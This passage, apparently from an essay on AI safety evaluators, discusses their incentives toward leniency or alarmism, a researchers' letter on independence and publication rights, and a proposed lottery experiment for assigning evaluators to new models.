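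Evaluators may also hesitate if their contacts inside a company are afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

Competition for attention could instead push evaluators toward alarming results, which attract more coverage than reassuring ones. A nonprofit may also depend on donors who worry about AI. Like the worry about leniency, this is an inference from incentives. The possibility is another reason to have a second team repeat some of the tests.

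There is also evidence of evaluators holding firm together. Several have adopted AEF-1, which includes questions about conflicts of interest. In September, evaluators published a letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, that sets out minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. It also opposes embedding evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. A shared standard helps, as an agreed limit did in the shared-resource experiments, because everyone can see who breaks it. But nobody can fine an evaluator that does, and a developer can still hire one that never signed.

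Developers' terms changed soon afterward. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports. METR's later agreement with Anthropic included most of what the letter had asked for on publication. The letter may have helped, but so may press attention and Amodei's earlier promise that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control.

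Evaluators can cooperate more easily while there are only a few dozen of them, many of them nonprofits whose staff care about the result. If the accord or a new law greatly increases demand for evaluations, more commercial firms will probably enter, giving developers more evaluators to choose from. Judging by the credit-rating model, this could lower standards unless the rules for choosing evaluators also change.

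Developers and evaluators could test that prediction with an experiment like the one in Gujarat. For a random half of new models, a lottery would choose the evaluator from a list of qualified teams. Developers would choose the evaluators for the other half, and a second team would repeat some of the tests on every model. If the evaluators chosen by developers missed more problems than those chosen by lottery, that would be direct evidence of softer standards. But with so few frontier developers, it might take years to collect enough cases.
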